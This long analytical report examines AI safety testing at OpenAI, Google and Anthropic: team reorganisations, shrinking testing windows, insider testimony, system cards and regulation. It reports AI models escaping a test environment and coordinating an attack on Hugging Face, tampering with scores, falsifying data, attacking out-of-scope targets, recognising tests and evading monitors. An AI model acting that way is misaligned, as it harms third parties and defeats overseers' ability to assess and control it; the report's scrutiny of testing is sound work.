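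Staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also feared they would know less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were working on, which would make it harder to know what to test for. Both concerns were predictions made before the move. Some staff asked to join research teams that were staying at DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The refusals suggest that Google wanted to keep the group together, which makes it less likely that it was scaling back the group's work.

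Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This may improve the teams' contact with one another, but it doesn't answer the worry about their contact with model developers. Pichai had given that contact as the reason for moving staff into DeepMind. Google could meet the objection by guaranteeing the group the same access to unreleased models as before, but it has not said publicly whether it has done so.

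### Should testers work inside the development team?

Chen argues that integration lets testers do more because they take part from the beginning. A safety team that receives a finished model two weeks before launch can ask for a delay or a filter. If the same team sees the model during training, it can ask the developers to change the training data, which may be cheaper and work better. TNW adds that many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams because a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. Boeing likewise failed to act on what its simulator sessions had revealed about the 737 MAX.

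Critics of the July reorganisation argue in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives a reason to take this concern seriously, because a manager judged on both progress and safety will find progress much easier to demonstrate. OpenAI's structure may also conflict with the European code, which separates risk monitoring from development in larger companies, depending on who has the monitoring role.

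A separate team may also notice risks that span several subjects. In the Hugging Face attack, around 1,200 AI agents built an unauthorised message board. Some broke out of the test environment and used the board to tell the others how, and about 700 then joined the attack. A cybersecurity specialist testing one agent at a time could have measured its hacking skill correctly but missed the message board. A single team covering every risk would be more likely to ask what happens when agents cooperate. But OpenAI had such a team at the time, so having one is evidently not enough. Under the new structure, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the separate findings, if either has the time and the information.

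Testers' access and authority can be arranged separately, though people in the dispute tend to treat them as a package. A company could seat testers beside the developers, give them every version of the model, and still have somebody outside research decide their pay and hear their objections. OpenAI's change in July probably improved its testers' access at some risk to their authority. Google's testers may have lost access without gaining much authority. They no longer answer to the people who build the models, but a test result showing that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for colleagues who are lobbying against new regulation.

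We can't judge the rest of the industry from two companies. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that Anthropic arguably spends more time than anyone studying how models could go wrong, while pushing just as hard to build more powerful ones. This is a journalist's impression, and reputation is a poor substitute for staffing figures. A useful comparison would need the number of safety staff at each company and the number of models they have to test.

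### Records that would show whether testing changed

The dates when testers first received each model would most directly test the case for integration. If OpenAI's testers got models ten weeks before launch in 2025 and now get them during training, Chen's promise of an earlier role has come true. If they now get them two weeks before launch, the merger has changed little besides reporting lines. Google's access records could similarly settle its employees' main complaint by showing whether the 90 people can still use unreleased versions of Gemini and read the developers' plans.

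Testers' authority is harder to measure. TNW suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the danger first. But a single pause is weak evidence of that authority, because a company with safer models would need fewer pauses. It would be better to list every delay or change testers requested, and compare how often they got it before and after the reorganisation. The number of requests also matters, because testers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

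Records of staff hours and computing power for each kind of risk, before and after July 2026, would decide between OpenAI's and the Financial Times's accounts of Preparedness. If hours for biological testing held steady and hours for cybersecurity rose, OpenAI's account would look right, whatever the team is called. If specialists spent half their time on product work for their new groups, the Financial Times would be right in substance, even if the team kept its name. The records should give computing power in absolute amounts for each model tested, because the Superalignment pledge shows how little a percentage can mean.

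## What testers and former staff say about time and resources

OpenAI does not appear to publish the hours it spends testing each model, so much of the public evidence about its testing comes from people who took part. Since 2024, employees and external testers have described testing windows of a few weeks or even days. They should know how long they had, but they may not know why the time was short. Most blame competition or fixed launch dates, not money or staff moving elsewhere.

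### From six months to a few days

OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had tested it for dangerous abilities in about a week. TechYes' *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* added this to a growing list of complaints about the company. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," said an anonymous source, whose use of "we" suggests involvement in the work. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The invitations suggest that managers expected the model to pass. They don't prove that a bad result would have been ignored, since OpenAI could still have cancelled the party.

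In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, eight people familiar with the company's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had once taken months. One person involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and a person who knew about that work said they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

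Those two months matter because, under the detection formula, a team that takes two months on average to find a particular flaw has a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within one week. This probably overstates what OpenAI lost, because the GPT-4 testers had to devise many of their methods as they went, while later teams could look for the same abilities from the first day. A new kind of ability might still take months to find.

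The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had left out some tests. Testers can assess how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as material about biology. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. This bears directly on whether the tests themselves changed, which a shorter testing period alone does not show. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods.

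A former technical employee objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, and then releasing a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It also said in its o3 system card that it ran a last round of automated tests on the versions it intended to launch. These tests should reveal a large change in a score the company already tracks, but they don't replace having people explore the final model.

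Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said it could spend less time on some tests because it had automated them. Both sides agree that testing had become quicker but disagree about how much the company lost as a result. Automation could easily justify spending less time on familiar tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about biology, which concerned work that OpenAI had reportedly not done at all on its newer models.

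### What external testers had

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar complaint about o3 under its own name. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated the model in "a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected the model to score higher if more effort went into the testing.

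According to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean by this that it had less time with o3 than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. Some readers had understood it that way. OpenAI's system card says METR's work spanned 15 days, while some of the Financial Times's sources described a window of less than a week. Testers evidently had different amounts of time with the same model.

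Even so, METR found that o3 cheated to get a better score in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts. METR also warned that its tests would not have detected some other kinds of bad behaviour, and that testing abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks. More time would have helped with the scores, but testing abilities before release would still not have been enough.

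Testers and system cards provide testing dates for other models. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release and had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. The blogger miclchen compiled dates for several more models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | Who tested it | Reported time |
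|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
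| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

Testing time dropped sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but did not decline steadily after that. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with either of the OpenAI models it had tested earlier that year. Only the GPT-5 window matches the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers had about a week with both Claude models, so short windows were not unique to OpenAI.

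The contrast with GPT-4 is also less stark than it looks, because the six months cover the whole testing effort and most of the later figures cover only one outside group. OpenAI says it ran its own tests throughout o3's training, so its staff may have tested the model for much longer than METR did.

### Shared access and expensive tests

By July 2026, testers were complaining about access and cost as well as time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't give the number of testers affected or name the developers. Testers also said they often had to share a single connection to a model, and that their use of it was capped.

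Suppose a test needs 100,000 answers from a model and the developer allows 1,000 an hour. A group with the whole allowance would finish in just over four days. If it shared the allowance equally with three other groups, it would need nearly 17 days and would complete only 42% of the test in a week. A developer could therefore offer the same week to more testers, truthfully report that it had increased external testing, and get less thorough work from each of them.

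Tests have become more expensive because larger ones use more computing power and because models now do so well on the old ones that harder ones are needed. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI developer dismissed the problem, saying that its model could find new flaws by itself. That might be cheaper, but a test made up only of flaws the model had already found would not show which ones it misses.

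Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought most of these problems, including short testing windows, limited access and costly tests, arose because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

Axios published its article a week after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during internal testing at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model could now do damage before public release, while it is still being trained or tested. If Hobbhahn is right, an extra month just before launch would help testers less than access during training. When OpenAI's managers moved safety under research in July, they said they wanted their own testers to have that earlier access.

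### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety team's work on transparency. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This work put him in a good position to compare what testers found with what the company published.

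Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as "the company sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He objected to the company's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, an approach that he said "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson thought those failures were growing as the models became more capable.

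According to a Chinese summary of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. The theory of organisational slack makes a similar prediction, that without slack, routine work continues but nobody has time for anything else. Robinson also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or stopping nuclear reactors from melting down. Hiring such people would change the kind of staff OpenAI has, but not necessarily the number.

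There is little sign that Robinson's own team was shrinking. On 10 September, less than a month before he left, he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. News reports of his essay quote no figures for testing hours or staff, so the essay is better evidence of the pace of launches than of testing capacity.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, monitoring its models better, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the week Robinson resigned, the company cancelled a launch of its Astra model after the model failed safety tests. The cancellation shows that the company could resist the pressure to ship, but it doesn't refute Robinson's account, since a company can stop one launch and still rush most of the others. A month earlier, OpenAI's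 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

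OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach. In a public statement reported by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said the dismissals followed a thorough investigation.

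The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press or acting improperly in their dealings with METR.

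Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have good reasons to control sensitive information about powerful models, and someone fired for breaking the rules would have an obvious reason to call it retaliation. But OpenAI also has an interest in keeping the details vague. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved.

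The dispute could affect testing whichever side is right. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also say that current employees are now afraid to speak. If so, journalists may hear fewer complaints about testing even if testing does not improve.

### How far to trust insiders

People who are content with their work rarely call a reporter. If OpenAI and its partners had 200 people testing models and 95% were satisfied, the ten who were not would be enough to supply all eight of the Financial Times's sources. A small group's opinion that testing has become "reckless" is therefore weak evidence of what most testers think. A statement that testers had less than a week is more useful, because the length of time does not depend on whether the person reporting it is satisfied, and system cards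 often confirm such figures.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. The Decoder, Windows Central and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* all repeat the Financial Times report, so they add no sources to its eight. Some of those eight may also have spoken to other publications. Fortune (2024) relied on current and former OpenAI employees too, but they all asked to remain anonymous, so readers cannot check whether the two groups overlap.

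People who resign have given something up, which makes them more credible in one respect. After the 2024 departures, Lawfare argued that anyone who truly feared AI would see OpenAI as perhaps the best place to reduce the danger, and would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting that work. Sceptics answer that some of these people are rich. After Robinson resigned, one commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Wealth makes it easier to resign, which weakens Lawfare's argument a little, but it has no bearing on how much time testers had.

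Confidentiality agreements distort the evidence in the opposite direction. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying such agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. The agreements may be part of the reason, because a general warning is legally safer than a description of a particular test, but vague charges are still hard for readers to check.

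External testers also have to be careful because they depend on developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that developers supply the access and computing credits it uses. OpenAI's contract terms, as noted earlier, also require its approval before testers publish. Such a tester has more to lose by complaining than by keeping quiet, so METR's mild remark about o3 deserves more weight than its wording suggests. METR is less dependent than some testers because it also tests models after release without the developer's help, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

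### Competition, launch dates or money

The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One of them also blamed demand for the technology, saying "they want it out faster." Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said the companies were "all in a rush" and that no law required them to tell the public what their models could do. The insider who described the GPT-4o launch blamed a date managers had set in advance, and Robinson blamed a culture of constant launches.

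Many employees seem to think no company can easily slow down alone. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and the industry to pace development jointly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This fits the racing model, which predicts short testing windows even when a developer's testing budget is growing.

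Several well-known departures in 2026 had other causes and should not count as evidence that a company cut its testing. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic citing "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Tech Brew reported. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, quit over the risk of human extinction. CBS News has also covered an Anthropic whistleblower's testimony, which it calls an "AI warning", but there seems to be no report that it concerned testing time or staff.

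Only a few witnesses mention a shortage of resources. Jan Leike said his team at OpenAI was short of computing power, but the team mainly researched future systems. The testers who spoke to Axios complained of rising costs, which can limit how much a group tests even if its budget stays the same. Attaullah Baig makes the clearest claim that a company put its staff elsewhere. He alleges that WhatsApp gave his security team none of its new engineers, but the allegation is disputed and his team mostly protected a service already in use. None of these people says that a company cut testers to pay for data centres.

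The testers' silence about money is only weak evidence that money played no part. Testers know the launch date but probably don't attend the meeting where managers choose it, and heavy spending on AI could be one reason managers wanted revenue sooner. Silence about staff is stronger evidence, because testers would notice if half their colleagues moved to product teams, and a reporter would probably print it. So at OpenAI, at least, the testimony points to a loss of time more than of people.

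## What published safety reports show, and what the law requires

System cards are useful for checking testers' complaints, because companies write the cards themselves and can't easily disown them. The largest AI developers now publish more test results than they did in 2023. But OpenAI released one model without a card, Google published the card for one of its models weeks late, and at least one outside tester of a leading model had only three days to test it. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some of this reporting, but they do much less to protect the number of testers or the time they get.

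### How the reports have changed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by at least five outside organisations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for three kinds of danger. The table compares these reports with earlier ones from the same companies.

| Model and date | Dangers covered | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
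| GPT-4, March 2023 | Twelve areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and disinformation | Alignment Research Center and more than 50 individual experts |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, plus deception, mental health and others | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | Few details of red-teaming | None mentioned at first, then unnamed testers |
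| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |

OpenAI covered many dangers from the start, but it now measures them in more detail. For Astra, it used eight current tests of biological ability alone and compared several results with human experts' scores. Its cybersecurity tests also became harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes hacking puzzles and five simulated networks of light to medium difficulty. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, and it broke into both.

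Outside testers don't always get the same model that users get. The Alignment Research Center, which examined whether GPT-4 could act on its own, did not have the final version. Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That was probably close enough for most purposes, but Apollo could not check any changes OpenAI made afterwards.

Most of the tests in the Astra card are automated, but the tests differ so much in size that the exact share would mean little. One automated comparison covered 54,218 coding tasks, while the attack on the browser was a single project that took the model 41 hours, supervised by experts who gave no advice.

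Anthropic's reports were already broad by May 2025, when its system card for the Claude 4 models covered sabotage, excessive flattery of users and resistance to misuse, and described a company-wide testing exercise. Such exercises add testing capacity that isn't included in a count of dedicated testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards, so the company has to check the restrictions as well as the model's abilities.

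Google has also widened its testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* of November 2025 still treated misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as an exploratory subject. A year later, the Argon report had at least 30 pages on loss of control. But Google has been slow to name its outside testers. The blogger Zvi complained that it had not named those who tested Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account.

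In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) named its partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, in a new kind of outside test. The method keeps the partners' questions secret so that developers can't use them to prepare later models. The trial used a Flash Lite model, which is smaller and cheaper than Google's most capable models.

### What outside testers found in a few days

Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss, even in a short time. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking puzzles and deliberately left a way to cheat by attacking the system that ran them. Astra never cheated this way, whereas the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made substantial attacks in 55.4% of attempts.

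The UK AI Security Institute built a different scenario, in which earlier attempts at a puzzle had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, for example by using a fake identity to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to two in 500 runs.

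Astra sometimes recognised that the environment was fake, so it might behave better in a real one. But OpenAI's result of zero attacks would have been misleading by itself. A second team got a different result because it tried a different idea, and a developer can't replace a second team by running its own test more often.

Short access still limited what the testers learned. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo had three days of access, but had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of those days. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

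Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way, although they look like a large improvement. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

If Astra had recognised the data test in half of the 10,000 runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, the 17 falsifications would have come from the other 5,000. The rate in those runs would be 0.34% rather than 0.17%, which is still very low. The bigger worry is that a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Even a million more runs might then not reveal how it behaves elsewhere, and testers would need time to build a more convincing test.

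Apollo's three days were short even by recent standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for OpenAI and puts the longest continuous access at two to three weeks. One of the nine, Microsoft's red team, is hardly independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The other groups that tested Astra may have had more time than Apollo.

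### Why a longer report need not mean deeper testing

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, is 319 pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong by someone who reads these cards closely, skips parts of it and only briefly covers what had changed little since earlier cards. Repeating a test on each new model is useful, but a report can get longer every year without containing more new ideas.

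Old tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known software flaws, even when it reasoned as little as possible. OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training, so it added a version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also retired several other tests that had become too easy. That is a good reason to drop a test, but dropping tests makes it harder to compare models from different years.

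Some tests contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. In a biology test, the model had to find the one protein in each set of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. A label in the testing software contained the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model worked out the answer from it. OpenAI found this by reading records of the model's work, which takes time but adds little to the length of a card.

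A model's test score can depend heavily on how the company counts refusals. On a set of questions about practical laboratory skills, Astra refused to answer many and scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The first figure could understate the model's ability, and the second probably overstates it.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards, and found that most reported only one of these tests. Readers need the first to judge how dangerous a model would be if somebody got around its safeguards, and the second to judge whether the safeguards work. OpenAI did both for Astra, and for several of the biology tests it used a version trained to answer harmful requests.

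In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and argues that readers should be able to follow the steps from a test result to a safety claim, and from that claim to the remaining risk. Otherwise, readers of even a detailed report mostly have to trust the company's judgement. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report that the company keeps private, partly because the details could help attackers.

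A developer may also have tested a model more thoroughly than its published report shows. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details privately with organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

### Missing, late and narrowed reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, or safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. OpenAI later published some safety scores for it. The omission is weak evidence that the company tested less, but it shows how much discretion a company has over which models get a report.

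Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that a Google product head had said the model did not need a card yet because the release was "experimental". The card's first version did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but gave no details about them.

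Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised governments it would publish such information, and that a spokesperson said the company had finished its tests before the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, suspected that the testing was unfinished even when the card appeared, but he told Fortune that Google might instead have withheld results until all its users had the model. The late card shows that Google delayed disclosure, but not when it did the tests.

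Google now publishes model cards regularly, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has 16 Gemini entries dated 2026 and 10 dated 2025. Some of those dates are for updates, so the counts are only a rough guide to the number of releases. If the number of models did rise that much, the same testing staff would have 37.5% less time for each.

OpenAI also narrowed what it tracks when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion from the catastrophic risks it measures for each major model. A year earlier, persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-scoring category. OpenAI said it would address the risk of persuasion through rules for users and for the model's behaviour, and by investigating misuse. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is close to what the racing model predicts.

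The Astra card still did not include persuasion among its tracked risks, though OpenAI did test whether Astra encourages users to depend on it emotionally. The change is good evidence that OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion, but there is no sign that it did so to save money. Measuring whether a model can change people's minds is slow and difficult, so companies under pressure would probably drop persuasion tests early. However, OpenAI may have judged persuasion less dangerous than the other risks.

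Anthropic made perhaps the most direct admission of time pressure in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It disclosed that, under this pressure, staff had used the model to debug its own testing tools, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence its own assessment. The disclosure shows a company using AI to make up for a shortage of testing time, though it doesn't show that any result was wrong.

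OpenAI reduces this risk by using older models to evaluate newer ones. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 to check Astra's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An older model has less opportunity to favour itself, but it may miss misbehaviour that a more capable model conceals. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

### Releases that test results delayed

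The Astra models are the best public evidence that test results can still delay a release. After the Hugging Face breach and Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, OpenAI began requiring models to pass alignment tests before wide use by staff, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Astra reached the public in September 2026 with a new system that monitors its actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI reports that this monitoring takes significant computing power, so some of its spending on AI now goes to safety.

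OpenAI called off the launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the week David Robinson resigned. Saachi Jain said the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards, according to *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), a summary of press reports by the radio station Talk 1200. The company also paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. AI agents had recently gone beyond their instructions and entered US government websites without permission.

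Google delayed wide access to Gemini 4 Argon but did not delay its launch. גינזבורג (2026) reported in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* that only security experts and selected partners could use the model at first. Two days earlier, President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, so Google had both political and technical reasons to be careful.

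These decisions slowed the companies down in a highly competitive market, which makes it hard to argue that their tests are only for show. But OpenAI introduced its stricter checks only after its models had attacked another company. Similarly, maintenance spending at Texas City rose only after equipment had begun to fail. The decisions also show little about how often testers ask for a delay and don't get one.

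### What the rules require

Many of the companies' testing promises are voluntary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, which describes the company's policy on dangerous abilities, commits it to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". Unless a law applies, Google mostly decides when to involve them. The table compares two American state laws, the EU's rules and a federal investigation.

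| Rule | Tests | Disclosure | Staff and time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Required for the most advanced models | Report to the EU's AI Office for each model | Adequate resources, with no minimum staff | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Company must follow its own published plan | Public plan, and a report with each new model | No minimum | In force since January 2026 |
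| New York's RAISE Act | Company must follow its own published plan | Public plan, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No minimum | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FTC inquiry | None | Companies must give records to investigators | None | Under way |

The European rules come closest to protecting testing capacity. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, including by red-teaming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the voluntary code of practice, but Meta refused. Signatories promise adequate staff, money and computing power, which would give regulators grounds to question a deep cut to testing. But a company that halved its testing team could argue that automation had kept its resources adequate. Signatories must also use independent outside testers for most of their riskiest models.

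SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but each company decides how much to promise and can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had applied in April 2025, OpenAI could still have dropped persuasion from its plan, though it might have had to explain why publicly.

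SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. A tester who learned that managers had skipped a test promised in the plan would probably be protected. One who thought eight days was too short might not be, unless the plan had promised more or the rush created a serious danger. The protection doesn't cover outside testers such as Apollo and METR, because they don't work for the developer.

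New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It mainly adds faster incident reporting and a new state office to oversee developers. Neither state requires a minimum number of testers or a minimum testing period.

The FTC has not issued any rule about AI testing. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

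The inquiry could reveal more about testing than any system card, because investigators can demand internal documents like those that revealed the cuts at BP and NASA. But the FTC is using its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that fears being accused of deception could respond by testing as thoroughly as it claims to or by making weaker claims about its testing.

### Do legally required checks survive better?

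Theories of budget pressure predict that companies will cut voluntary checks before those the law requires. Tests for manipulation offer a rough comparison. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, before the European code was final. The code, published that July, lists four dangers that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google added manipulation to its own policy in September, and its Argon report lists the same four dangers as the code.

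This timing fits the idea that the law protects tests, but OpenAI signed the same code and has not put persuasion back on its public list. It may cover persuasion in its reports to the AI Office, which are not usually public. If it doesn't, the company has not resumed a test it had stopped, despite its legal commitment.

The missing and late cards of April 2025 also fit the prediction, because neither the European rules for these models nor California's law applied yet. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model, after both had taken effect. But Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, before California's law took effect, and Anthropic had been publishing long cards for some time. Embarrassment over the earlier gaps might explain the improvement just as well as the law does.

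The EU may also have chosen checks that companies were willing to keep anyway. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* that for most of the safety measures in a draft of the code, at least five companies had already described something similar in their own documents. To separate the effect of the law from the companies' own preferences, researchers would need to track checks that companies disliked before the law required them.

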